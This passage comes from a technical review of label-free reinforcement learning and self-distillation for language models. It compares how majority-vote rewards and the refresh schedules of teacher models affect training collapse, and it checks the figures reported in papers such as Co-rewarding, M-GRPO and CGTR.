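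A small set of problems with known answers is enough to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gain. However, early stopping doesn't allow the policy to keep improving beyond the best point in the run.

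Shafayat and colleagues also tried a frozen evaluator. Before training, they had the starting model vote on every problem and stored the winning answers as labels. A policy that always answers "1" then earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1, because the labels don't change to match the policy. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can cause instability. However, stored labels keep the starting model's mistakes, even if the policy later learns to solve those problems.

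*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* uses the current policy to compute a different kind of reward. It divides a solution into steps and computes, after each step, how probable the policy finds the various final answers. It rewards solutions whose steps favour their own final answer early and consistently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the steps of correct solutions favoured their own answer 82% of the time, compared with 24% for incorrect ones. In training, this reward identified correct answers more reliably than a majority vote, even though the evaluator had no lag. The final benefit was small, though, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scoring 68.2% on MATH500, a 500-problem mathematics test, compared with 67.8% for a majority-vote method. A policy might learn to earn this reward by stating an answer at the start and repeating it.

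### A slower copy supplies all the votes

In Co-rewarding-II, a method from *Co-rewarding*, the labels come from a teacher model that is a moving average of the policy. The teacher generates eight answers to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. The policy also generates eight answers, and each one that matches the label receives a reward. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the policy. The policy's own answers aren't counted in the vote, so it affects the labels only through the moving average.

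The mixing rate decreases during the run. The published formula, with the retained share converted to a mixing rate, is

$$a_k=\frac{0.0099}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

where $k$ is the current step and $K$ is the total number. The rate starts near 0.0099 and falls to zero. At the end, the share of the starting model's weights left in the teacher is $\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-a_k)$.

The training curves for DAPO-14k, the English-language part of DAPO, run to about 300 steps. This is plausible for about 14,100 questions, since 300 steps would be slightly less than three passes if each batch contains 128 questions and one pass takes 110 steps. For $K=300$, the product above is 0.226, so the final teacher still carries about 23% of the initial weights. This figure is calculated from the schedule; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues do not report it. Their text gives the final mixing rate as 0.0001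 instead of zero, which would lower the result to 22%. Three passes, or 330 steps, would lower it to about 20%.

By the same calculation, policies from the first 150 steps make up about 54% of the final teacher, and those from the last 150 steps about 23%. If the starting weights count as 300 steps old, the teacher's mean lag is about 210 steps.

The lag makes a constant answer earn much less reward. If the policy suddenly starts answering "1" to everything, the teacher's votes hardly change at first, so the policy loses reward on most questions and training pushes it back. With SRT, the same change immediately earns a higher reward.

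Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 MATH test questions while training models from the Qwen and Llama families. Policies trained on their own votes collapsed on both MATH and DAPO-14k, while Co-rewarding-II stayed stable. The accuracy of labels from the current policy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, whereas it hardly changed with a frozen teacher and improved steadily with the moving-average teacher.

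The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO-14k:

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.82% | 72.4% | 20.93% | 3.75% |
| Current policy's votes | 91.66% | 78.6% | 50.00% | 11.25% |
| Frozen teacher's votes | 88.40% | 78.0% | 51.66% | 15.94% |
| Moving-average teacher's votes | 94.01% | 80.6% | 54.37% | 16.35% |
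| Correct answers | 87.19% | 86.6% | 61.75% | 24.58% |

The scores for the current policy's votes probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse, since they are far higher than its later label accuracy would suggest. If so, the table understates how much better the slower teachers are at the end of training.

Updating the teacher instead of freezing it raised the GSM8K score by 5.61 points, from 88.40% to 94.01%. This is the largest gain among the 16 comparisons that can be made from the study's results, across two models, two training sets and four mathematics tests. The updated teacher scored higher in 15 and tied in one, with a median gain of about 1.9 points. This consistency suggests a real benefit, but the study does not report how much scores vary between training runs.

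GSM8K is also a poor measure of mathematical ability here. Before training, the model solved 72.4% of the MATH500 problems but only 27.82% of the easier GSM8K problems, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Much of the improvement on GSM8K may come from learning that form. On the three harder tests, training on correct answers was clearly better than training on any kind of vote.

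These results are compatible with the SRT results for stored labels. In both studies, a frozen evaluator avoided the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues compared training curves, where the 1.9-point median gain from updating would be hard to see, and their starting model was already specialised in mathematics.

Freezing the teacher in Co-rewarding-II changes more than the labels, because the method saves memory by also using the teacher as the reference model for GRPO's KL penalty. With a frozen teacher, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model throughout the run, which could limit its progress even if the labels were equally good. Using a separate frozen reference model in both conditions would isolate the effect of updating the votes.

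The proposition also holds for a slower teacher. In the simplified case, where each question has its own scores, the teacher and the policy begin with the same most likely answer. Training raises that answer's score in the policy, and the moving average then raises it in the teacher. The leading answer never changes, so label accuracy can rise only because small samples select that answer more reliably. Any further improvement must come from shared weights, when training on some questions helps the model solve others. Shared weights also let a constant answer spread across questions, and the slower teacher gives training time to correct it.

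The study also tested Co-rewarding-I, a safeguard that doesn't use lag. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question, and the policy's votes on the rephrased version become the label for the original, and vice versa. This was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Rephrasing protects against answers that depend on the wording of a question, but not against a policy that always answers "0", because its votes match under any wording.

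### A slower copy supplies a quarter of the votes

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines votes from the current policy and a slower copy, which is a moving average of the policy. In the main experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the policy generates 24 answers to each question and the slower copy generates eight. The most common answer among all 32 becomes the label, and GRPO trains the policy on its own 24. The paper gives 0.01 as an example of a suitable mixing rate, which corresponds to a mean lag of 99 steps.

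A quarter of the votes cannot always stop the policy from choosing the label. Suppose that all eight votes from the copy are correct, and that $w$ of the policy's 24 votes agree on one wrong answer. Even if the policy's remaining votes are also correct, the correct answer has only $8+(24-w)=32-w$ votes. The wrong answer wins if

$$w>32-w,\quad\text{that is, if } w>16$$

A wrong answer therefore wins with 17 of the current policy's 24 votes (71%), even if all the other votes, including the copy's, go to the correct answer. If the policy's other votes are scattered over different answers, nine votes are enough to beat a unanimous copy. In SRT, where all 32 votes come from the current policy, a wrong answer also needs 17 votes to win when all the others go to the correct answer, but that is only 53% of the policy's votes.

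In general, if the copy casts a share $c$ of the votes, all for the correct answer, a wrong answer needs more than $1/(2(1-c))$ of the policy's votes to be certain of winning. At $c=1/2$ this threshold is 100%, so a unanimous copy can never lose. In M-GRPO the copy casts a quarter of the votes, which can tip a divided vote but cannot reverse a collapse once nearly all of the policy's answers agree. If the policy stayed in that state, a mixing rate of 0.01 would also move the copy's weights about 63% of the way to the policy's within 100 steps.

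Bai and colleagues trained on MATH without its answers. The table shows their main results, where GPQA is a test of graduate-level science and Diamond is a selected subset of it:

| Method and checkpoint | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT, best | 79.20% | 12.50% | 11.67% | 38.26% | 35.04% |
| SRT, final | 47.50% | 7.50% | 8.75% | 28.54% | 25.89% |
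| M-GRPO, probably without filter, final | 79.70% | 12.50% | 13.33% | 37.94% | 37.72% |
| M-GRPO with filter, final | 79.75% | 14.58% | 14.17% | 39.65% | 35.49% |

The published table labels both the second and third rows as SRT's final checkpoint, but the third row is almost certainly M-GRPO without its entropy filter. In the text, Bai and colleagues claim that M-GRPO beats SRT's best score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 7.43 points, which is exactly the difference between the third row's 27.12% and SRT's best score of 19.69%.

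Other figures in the text do not match any of the tables. M-GRPO's final GPQA score is 40.09% in the text, but in the main table it is 37.72% without the filter and 35.49% with it. The claimed gain on AIME 2024 is 2.92 points, but the gain in the table is 2.08. The MATH500 scores agree more closely. However, 79.75% of 500 questions is not a whole number, so that score must average several attempts, although the text describes only one.

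The comparison of best scores also mixes different settings. SRT's best score of 79.20% comes from a run with 64 answers per question, while M-GRPO's 79.75% comes from a run with 32. With 32 answers, SRT peaked at only 74.05%. But SRT's peak varied irregularly with the number of answers (75.15% with 16, 74.05% with 32, 79.20% with 64 and 76.20% with 128), so differences of a few points, including the wider gap at 32 answers, may be chance. SRT's fall from 79.20% to 47.50% is much larger, and M-GRPO finished training without such a fall.

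More votes from the current policy delayed SRT's collapse but did not prevent it. This fits the proposition, because a larger sample identifies the policy's most likely answer more accurately but gives no independent information about whether that answer is correct. M-GRPO with its filter scored 77.60% with eight answers per question and 79.50% with 256.

The SRT collapse in this study may also differ from the one on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward jump as accuracy fell, while Bai and colleagues report that the training reward crashed along with accuracy. If the reward Bai and colleagues plot is agreement with the vote, the policy's answers had become less consistent rather than settling on a constant answer. If it is agreement with the withheld correct answers, the two collapses could be the same.

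### What the entropy filter adds

M-GRPO's second component removes answers that the model produced with unusual confidence. For each question, the program calculates the entropy of all 32 answers, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing each one. It finds the first and third quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and discards every answer with entropy below

$$Q_1-0.75\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

If the quartiles are 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the cut-off is 0.15. The cut-off adapts to each question, so the share of answers the filter discards varies. Discarded answers are excluded from both the vote and training. Bai and colleagues added the filter because the policy's entropy fell steeply early in SRT, which leaves less variety for training to select from.

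If the third row is M-GRPO without the filter, the slower copy accounts for nearly all of the stability. It raised the final MATH500 score from 47.50% to 79.70%, and the filter added 0.05 points. On AIME 2024, the filter added 2.08 points, which is five more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each). On GPQA, the filter lowered the score by 2.23 points. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the filter helps.

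The filter also does not target the kind of collapse that occurred on DAPO, where the policy surrounded its constant answer with nearly random text. Such text has high entropy, and the filter removes only low-entropy answers.

In M-GRPO, the filter can change the slower copy's share of the votes. It can discard at most about eight of the 32 answers. If all eight came from the current policy, the copy's share would rise from a quarter to a third. A wrong answer would then need 13 of the policy's 16 remaining votes, or 81%, to win if all the copy's votes and the rest of the policy's went to the correct answer. The filter could therefore give the copy more influence even if removing confident answers had no benefit of its own. A run of SRT with the filter but without the slower copy would separate these effects, but the study doesn't include one.

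## A sweep of refresh intervals in self-distillation

The majority-vote experiments compared a few update rules at one setting each. Guo and colleagues varied the refresh interval, from every step to every fifty steps, in self on-policy distillation. They concluded that stable training depends on keeping the teacher completely frozen between copies, not on its average lag behind the policy. They also found that the interval that worked best over 100 steps ruined the policy within 300, and they designed a refresh rule to prevent this.

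### The policy, the teacher and the loss

The policy is Qwen3-8B, and the main task is the Chemistry part of SciKnowEval, a collection of undergraduate science questions with four options each. The task has 1,890 training questions and 210 test questions. At each step the policy generates four answers to each of 16 questions, so 100 steps cover about 85% of the training set and 300 steps cover it about two and a half times.

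As in the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher receives another correct answer from the same group of four if there is one, and otherwise any feedback from the environment. If there is neither, the answer contributes nothing to the distillation.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p$ be the policy's distribution over the next token, $q$ the teacher's, and $m=(p+q)/2$ their average. Then

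$$J=\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. $J$ is zero when the two distributions agree and never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so a single token that the teacher considers almost impossible cannot dominate the loss. To save memory, the program compares only the 20 tokens that the policy finds most probable and pools all the others into one category.

The paper's two versions describe the teacher differently. The first version, from June 2026, writes the objective as the task reward minus a multiple of the divergence between policy and teacher, both given the same prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of self-distillation, therefore describes the experiment as a comparison without extra information, in which the teacher is only a past checkpoint. The revised version, which appeared after the review, describes the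 extra information in the teacher's prompt. Without that information, the teacher acts only as a KL penalty.

### Results after 100 steps

Each schedule had one run. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers after step 100, with 16 attempts at each test question. For comparison, Hübotter and colleagues measured 0.412 for the untrained model on Chemistry.

| Update rule | Mean lag over the run | Copies that could affect the test | Test accuracy | Mean entropy | Mean divergence |
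|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M=1$ | 0 | – | stopped at step 16 | about 1.05 | – |
| $M=2$ | 0.5 | 49 | 0.225 | 0.900 | 0.031 |
| $M=3$ | 1 | 33 | 0.673 | 1.715 | 0.085 |
| $M=4$ | 1.5 | 24 | 0.656 | 1.536 | 0.053 |
| $M=5$ | 2 | 19 | 0.653 | 2.001 | 0.064 |
| $M=8$ | 3.5 | 12 | 0.596 | 1.413 | 0.004 |
| $M=10$ | 4.5 | 9 | 0.669 | 0.545 | 0.025 |
| $M=20$ | 9.5 | 4 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.004 |
| $M=50$ | 24.5 | 1 | 0.755 | 0.499 | 0.005 |
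| Frozen teacher | about 50 | 0 | 0.697 | 0.437 | 0.008 |
| Moving average, mixing rate 0.1 | about 8 | every step | 0.645 | 1.417 | 0.005 |
| Moving average, mixing rate 0.04 | about 18 | every step | 0.713 | 0.727 | 0.022 |

The lags and the numbers of copies follow from the update rules, while the other columns are measurements. At $M=1$, the answers had grown uncontrollably long by step 10, and the run ended without a test score. At $M=2$, the paper marks a collapse at step 87. At step 100, the policy scored 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

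Steps 10 and 87 mark runaway behaviour. It is unknown when accuracy fell, because the sweep tested it only at step 100. The first version of the paper marked a collapse whenever its length measure exceeded 8,000. Lengths peaked at 12,932 in the run with $M=8$ and at 15,704 in the run with a mixing rate of 0.1, so both also collapsed by that rule, but the published table does not mark either as a collapse.

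### Why the shortest intervals failed

Guo and colleagues call the failure at $M=1$ and $M=2$ reference collapse. In their account, a teacher with almost the same weights as the policy makes almost the same predictions, so the divergence falls towards zero and nothing restrains the policy.

This account is hard to reconcile with either description of the teacher. If the teacher has no extra information, the divergence vanishes at $M=1$, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward. But Hübotter and colleagues trained the same model on the same task with GRPO and no teacher, and its accuracy rose to 74.5%. Losing the teacher is therefore not enough to make answers run away within ten steps, although the learning rate or another setting could have made this run more fragile. If the teacher sees a correct answer, the divergence does not vanish even at $M=1$.

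The measured divergences do not fit the account well either. The average at $M=2$ was about six times the average at $M=50$, and the largest averages came from intervals of three to five steps. The best run had one of the lowest divergences, so a low divergence cannot be a sign of an ineffective teacher.

*CRISP* (2026) found a similar failure in a setting where the teacher's signal could not vanish. It trains a model to reason more briefly, with a teacher that is a copy of the policy instructed to be concise. The teacher is refreshed every 50 steps by default, and an interval of 30 worked about as well. Refreshing it at every step made the answers grow longer until training collapsed, even though the teacher always had the instruction to be concise. This is further evidence that very short intervals are risky, but it suggests a cause other than a missing signal.

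One possible cause is that the teacher's influence compounds with each copy. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives this effect for a model that runs the same layers several times before it predicts a token. The teacher exaggerates the difference between the model's final prediction and the prediction after an earlier pass. Let $\log\pi_k$ be the policy's log-probability for a token after $k$ refreshes, $\ell$ the log-probability after the earlier pass, and $w$ the strength of the exaggeration. The teacher's target is $(1+w)\log\pi_k-w\,\ell$. If the policy reaches each target before the next refresh and $\ell$ stays the same, then, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one,

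$$\log\pi_k-\ell=(1+w)^k\,(\log\pi_0-\ell)$$

With $w=0.1$, ten refreshes multiply the original difference by 2.6, and fifty multiply it by 117. With a frozen teacher, there is only one such round. In the Chemistry experiment, the exaggeration would come from the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. It would grow more slowly there, because one or two gradient steps do not bring the policy all the way to the teacher. Guo and colleagues did not test for this effect.

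*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that policies also collapsed into long, repetitive answers under a teacher that was never refreshed. The teacher rated such answers highly even before training, although it rarely wrote them. With the teacher still fixed, leaving truncated answers out of the loss reduced the problem, as did starting from a policy that had first been trained on example solutions. Runaway length is therefore not proof of a badly chosen refresh interval.

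Length may also explain some of the low scores in the middle of the sweep, because an answer that reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens before it states a letter earns no reward and counts as wrong. The average length was 7,942 tokens at $M=8$ and 8,242 at a mixing rate of 0.1, compared with 2,000 to 2,900 in most other runs. These averages must include more than the answer, since 8,242 is over the limit.

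A short interval is not always fatal, since Yin and colleagues obtained their best results with Qwen3-8B from a teacher refreshed at every step.

### Does freezing matter more than lag?

The argument for freezing depends mainly on two runs. Guo and colleagues chose a mixing rate of 0.04 to give the moving average the same mean lag as the hard refresh at $M=50$. The hard refresh scored 0.755 and the moving average 0.713, a difference of about nine test questions. The hard refresh also had lower and steadier entropy. Since the lags were meant to be equal, they credit the difference to the isolation periods between copies.

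Over such a short run, however, the lags were not quite equal. The moving average lagged by about 18 steps and the hard refresh by 24.5.

The sweep also contains another pair with similar lag, which the paper does not discuss. A hard refresh at $M=20$ has a mean lag of 9.5 steps, and a moving average with a mixing rate of 0.1 has a long-run mean lag of 9. The moving average was slightly more accurate (0.645 against 0.629), while the hard refresh again had much lower entropy (0.595 against 1.417). Freezing between copies may well make the policy's outputs steadier, but it coincided with higher accuracy in only one of the two pairs.

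Longer isolation did not consistently improve accuracy across the sweep, as it should have if isolation were the main cause of good results. Accuracy fell from 0.673 at $M=3$ to 0.629 at $M=20$. The moving average at 0.04, which has no isolation, beat every hard refresh except $M=50$. The frozen teacher, which is isolated for the whole run, also scored lower than $M=50$.

At $M=50$, only the copy at step 50 could affect the test result, because the copy at step 100 came too late. The teacher had the initial weights for the first half of the run and the weights from step 50 for the second half. This schedule is identical to the frozen teacher until step 50, so comparing the two shows the effect of one copy halfway through. The run with the copy scored 0.058 higher, but there was only one run of each method.

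It is hard to say how much of the pattern is chance. Some schedules in the longer runs had three seeds, and the final scores of the stable ones had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.012. If the sweep's scores vary as little, the advantage of $M=50$ is real, but so is the decline between $M=3$ and $M=20$, which counts against a general benefit from isolation. If they vary much more, neither pattern is reliable. The first 300-step run with $M=50$ gives some sign of extra variation, because it never scored above 0.744, although the sweep had recorded 0.755 at step 100. The long run raised the learning rate gradually over its first ten steps and the sweep did not, which could also explain the difference.

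### Three diagnostics

Guo and colleagues propose three measurements that could reveal a harmful refresh before accuracy falls.

The first is how the divergence between policy and teacher changes over time. They expect a brief spike after a healthy refresh, while the policy adapts to a better teacher. They expect no spike after a harmful one, but a slow rise in entropy. Copying makes the two models' weights equal, so the spike must come from the following steps, as the policy moves. A missing spike could also mean that the policy had little left to learn from the new teacher.

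Refresh shock is the distance that the teacher's weights jump:

$$S_t=\|\theta_t-\phi_{t-1}\|$$

where $\theta_t$ are the policy's weights and $\phi_{t-1}$ the teacher's weights before the copy. The size of the shock does not show whether the refresh was good, since a large improvement and a large deterioration can move the weights equally far. The authors therefore read it together with the divergence.

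The remaining diagnostic compares the longest answer with the average answer over the last $w$ steps:

$$R_t=\frac{\max(\text{length})}{\operatorname{mean}(\text{length})}$$

A few answers can become extremely long while the average still looks normal, so this ratio may rise early. In the $M=2$ run, it rose about 12 steps before the marked collapse. The first version of the paper gave a warning time of about 35 steps. According to that version, the ratio stayed below 3.0 in stable runs and rose above 4.0 shortly before the collapses, and the alarm threshold was 3.2.

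The ratio is sensitive to single answers. At each step the policy writes 64 answers, and one that reaches the 8,192-token limit sets off the alarm whenever the average is below 2,560 tokens. Once nearly every answer approaches the limit, the maximum and the average are almost equal and the ratio falls back towards 1. A monitor based only on this ratio would then classify a completely runaway policy as safe, so the average length needs monitoring too.

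### What happened over 300 steps

The next experiment compared three schedules over 300 training steps on Chemistry: the hard refresh at $M=50$, the moving average at 0.04, and the paper's own rule, Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh (CGTR), which copies the policy only after its reward has risen.

With $M=50$, the policy reached its best score, 0.744, at step 187. At step 189 it scored 0.000, and it never recovered. Guessing would have scored about 0.25, so the policy had stopped producing valid answers and was producing repetitive text instead.

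The moving average did not collapse. It peaked at 0.798 and settled at 0.713, while its entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. In natural units, an entropy of 3.0 is equivalent to an even choice among about 20 tokens at every position. CGTR peaked at 0.809 and ended at 0.806 after three refreshes.

The revised paper repeats this comparison with two more seeds and does the same for the Biology part of SciKnowEval. The table shows means over three seeds:

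| Task and schedule | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy | Runs that collapsed | Steps of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, $M=50$ | 0.000 | 0.752 | 3 of 3 | 189–230 |
| Chemistry, moving average | 0.711 | 0.795 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Chemistry, CGTR | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Biology, $M=50$ | 0.000 | 0.554 | 3 of 3 | 120–170 |
| Biology, moving average | 0.471 | 0.567 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Biology, CGTR | 0.482 | 0.573 | 0 of 3 | – |

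The collapse at $M=50$ is therefore repeatable, and a test at step 100 would have missed all six cases. The authors point out that three runs without a collapse do not guarantee that a schedule is safe.

On Chemistry, CGTR beats the moving average mostly because it keeps its gains. Their final scores differ by 0.094, but their peak scores differ by only 0.014. An engineer with a separate set of questions for choosing a checkpoint could have kept most of the moving average's gains. The peak scores are slightly too high for every schedule, because each is the highest of many scores on the test set itself.

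Guo and colleagues attribute the moving average's decline to contamination, in which the teacher absorbs a little of the policy's drift at every step and the drift accumulates. But a hard refresh copies all of the policy's current drift into the teacher at once, so accumulated drift alone cannot explain why the two rules give different results.

### Whether the copy at step 150 caused the collapse

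Guo and colleagues trace the damage on Chemistry to the copy made at step 150, when the policy's entropy was about 0.98, compared with an average of 0.54 over the run. They think the policy was only briefly disturbed, but copying it into the teacher made the disturbance permanent. They call this state-oblivious collapse because the refresh follows a fixed schedule, regardless of the policy's condition.

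The sequence of events in that run only weakly supports this explanation. After the copy, the policy kept working for 37 steps and reached its best score, then collapsed within two steps. An entropy of 0.98 is not obviously dangerous either, because the moving-average run continued at three times that level.

The first version adds that no later refresh could restore the policy, because the divergence penalty has no effect once the teacher matches a degenerate policy. At step 189, however, the teacher still had a working model's weights, copied at step 150, and it could not take on the degenerate weights until the next copy at step 200. The loss of the penalty may therefore explain why the policy did not recover, but it does not explain the initial failure.

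A control experiment in the revised version provides better evidence. The teacher in use at step 100 of the $M=50$ run was kept frozen until step 300, and the policy did not collapse, ending at 0.765. Up to step 189, the control's schedule differs from that of the collapsed run only in omitting the copy at step 150, so that copy probably contributed to the collapse. The control is a single run, but the $M=50$ schedule with its later copies collapsed in all three seeds.

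The control doesn't show that the timing was bad, because it removes every later copy, well timed or not. A copy taken at a more stable point, such as step 140 or 160, might have been just as harmful. Moving only the step-150 copy to one of those steps would test the claim directly. Another test would be to use the step-150 weights as the teacher in an otherwise stable run and see whether it collapses. The extra seeds don't settle the question either, since the run that collapsed at step 230 had received another copy at step 200.

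Copying the model at fixed intervals is not always harmful. With $M=50$, runs on Physics and on a tool-use task made the same number of copies in 300 steps without collapsing, although tool-use accuracy fell from a peak of 0.612 to 0.467.

### Refreshing only after the reward has risen

CGTR replaces the clock with three conditions. Every five steps, the program checks the following:

1. **Isolation:** at least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
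2. **Reward:** the average training reward over the last five steps exceeds $r_{\text{ref}}+0.05$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the average at the last refresh.
3. **Length:** the longest answer of the last five steps is at most 3.2 times as long as the average answer.

The program copies the policy's weights into the teacher and sets $r_{\text{ref}}$ to the current average only if all three conditions hold. None of the checks needs an extra model, but the reward check needs a trustworthy reward. Here the reward comes from a program that compares the chosen letter with the correct one, so the rule depends on the answer key as an anchor. If the reward came from a judge that drifts along with the policy, a rising score could trigger a copy at the wrong time.

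Under the reward condition, each refresh raises the average reward required for the next. The reward cannot exceed 1, so refreshes must eventually stop. In the first Chemistry run, the teacher was refreshed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The average reward at step 130 was 0.844, which set the next threshold at 0.894. The policy never reached it, so the teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806.

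The 0.05 threshold is not very high relative to the noise. The paper's estimate of the noise in a five-step average is about 0.02, so 0.05 is about 2.5 times as large. But the condition compares two such averages. Each contains 320 rewards, and if these are independent and about 70% of the answers are correct, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.036. The real error is larger because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Some refreshes may therefore happen by chance, and an average that is high by chance also raises the level required for the next refresh.

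To see what each condition contributes, the authors removed one at a time on Chemistry, with one run each:

| Conditions in use | Refreshes | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.806 | 0.809 | none |
| Without isolation | 12 | 0.731 | 0.768 | none |
| Without reward | 6 | 0.000 | 0.781 | step 218 |
| Without length | 4 | 0.771 | 0.792 | none |

Only removing the reward condition led to a collapse. The number of copies can't fully explain this, because the run without isolation made twice as many and did not collapse. This supports the idea that the policy's state at the time of the copy matters. But how late in training the copies happen could also matter. With the reward condition, copies happen while the policy is still improving, which on Chemistry is mostly early in training. Without it, copies continue after the gains have slowed. The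 ablation therefore can't show whether the collapse came from copying the policy in a bad state or from copying it late in training.

These runs are also relevant to the claim about freezing. Removing the isolation condition lowered final accuracy by 0.075 but did not cause a collapse, while training collapsed every time under the fixed schedule with the longest isolation periods. Isolation is not sufficient by itself, but it seems to help when something else prevents bad copies.

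All the thresholds came from the 100-step Chemistry sweep and were then used unchanged on three other tasks. The table gives final accuracy after 300 steps in the original single runs. The untrained scores come from Hübotter and colleagues, who measured the same model on the same tasks.

| Task | Test questions | Untrained | $M=50$ | Moving average, 0.04 | CGTR | CGTR refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
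| Chemistry | 210 | 0.412 | 0.000 | 0.713 | 0.806 | 3 |
| Biology | 50 | 0.308 | 0.000 | 0.471 | 0.485 | 2 |
| Physics | 80 | 0.592 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.703 | 1 |
| ToolUse | 394 | 0.575 | 0.467 | 0.481 | 0.536 | 2 |

CGTR finished first on all four tasks, but its margins on the small test sets mean little. On Biology, it led the moving average by 0.014, which is less than one test question. When each threshold was varied on Biology, final accuracy stayed between 0.463 and 0.485 and no run collapsed. This is good evidence that the rule does not need exact settings to avoid collapse. The scores differ by only about one question, so they give little evidence about which setting is best.

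On ToolUse, where the policy has to choose the right software tool and fill in its arguments, all three schedules peaked above 0.61 but ended below the untrained score. The two studies may have split the questions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CGTR slowed the decline on this task without preventing it.

CGTR refreshed its teacher so rarely that it resembled a frozen teacher for most of each run. On Physics, it made only one copy, at step 180. A fair test of the gate would therefore compare it with making a few copies at fixed times. On Chemistry, a teacher frozen from the start ended at 0.725, one frozen at step 100 ended at 0.765, and CGTR ended at 0.806. The paper acknowledges that a different freeze time might have done better. The experiments did not include an interval of 100 steps, which would have made two copies before the end of the run, and the paper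 reports no frozen controls for the other tasks.

The conclusions about moving averages also go beyond the evidence. The first version of the paper attributes the same weakness to a moving average at any mixing rate, but the experiments tried only 0.1 and 0.04. Hübotter and colleagues use a rate of 0.01, which makes the teacher change a quarter as fast as at 0.04. Their best scores within five hours of training were 0.809 on Chemistry (CGTR peaked at 0.809), 0.568 on Biology (CGTR 0.573), 0.756 on Physics (CGTR 0.735) and 0.685 on ToolUse (CGTR 0.643). These figures show that a policy can reach similar accuracy without a gate, but because they are peaks and the training settings differed, they do not show how well a slower average would hold its gains over 300 steps.

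A gate can also use a signal other than the reward. *Beyond the Last Loop* refreshes its teacher only when an average falls below a threshold, so the pace depends on how quickly the policy learns to match the current teacher. Such a rule could work without correct answers to check against, but a policy can match its teacher closely without becoming more accurate.

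## A teacher refreshed at every step that did not collapse

When Guo and colleagues refreshed the teacher at every step, the policy's answers ran out of control within ten steps. Yin and colleagues, at Meta AI and the University of California, Riverside, also refreshed the teacher at every step, using a model of the same size and family, Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on contest mathematics more than tripled and held for 200 steps. Their method, Dynamic Co-Evolution, gives a copy of the current policy the verified solution in its prompt, then trains the policy to match the copy's token probabilities. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, did collapse.

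### The frozen teacher that came before

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the earlier method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The teacher in OPSD is the starting model with a reference solution in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues froze the teacher because this made training more stable and kept the policy close to the starting model.

Freezing the teacher left some sources of instability. With Qwen3-8B, divergence averaged 0.79 per token for words such as "wait" and "maybe" but 0.06 for mathematical terms, so style dominated the training signal. Zhao and colleagues therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss. Without the cap, a 1.7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy during training. They also warn that training for more than 100 steps can end in collapse, even with a frozen teacher.

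### Why identical weights still give a signal

Let $x$ be the problem, $g$ the verified solution and $y$ the policy's answer. At step $k$, when the weights are $\theta_k$, Dynamic Co-Evolution minimises

$$L_G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}D\big(q_t\,\|\,p_t\big)\right]$$

$$p_t=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad q_t=\pi_{\theta_k}(\cdot\mid x,\,g,\,y_{<t})$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens scored and $D$ is the KL divergence. The teacher's distribution $q_t$ comes first, so this is the forward KL. The program blocks gradients through $q_t$, takes one gradient step on 16 problems with one answer each, and uses the new weights for both roles in the next step.

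The teacher and the policy have identical weights, so the whole signal comes from the solution in the teacher's prompt. If the solution raises the probability of "Wait" after a mistake from 0.1 to 0.3, the gradient step raises that word's score in the policy, whose prompt doesn't include the solution. In *RISE* (2026), the teacher's prompt has no solution either, and the signal comes from extending the policy's most recent update beyond the current weights.

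In the main run, the effect of the solution grew during training. Yin and colleagues found that the divergence between teacher and policy on a fixed set of correct answers rose from 0.13 at step 10 to 0.44 at step 200. By then, the solution also made these answers more likely, by a factor of about 1.9 per token. Since the answers came from an earlier model, part of the change may reflect the policy moving away from its old way of writing.

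### Evidence that a frozen teacher goes stale

The argument against freezing the teacher is based partly on the probes of incorrect AIME answers described earlier, in which the frozen teacher assigned a probability of 94.5% to stopping and only 22.0% to correction words.

Yin and colleagues repeated the probes during a run with a refreshed teacher. Over 200 steps, the teacher's average probability of stopping fell from 90.4% to 41.3%, and its probability for the correction words rose from 32.8% to 77.4%. The refreshed teacher starts with the same weights as the frozen one, but its starting probabilities differ, probably because the two methods lay out the prompt differently.

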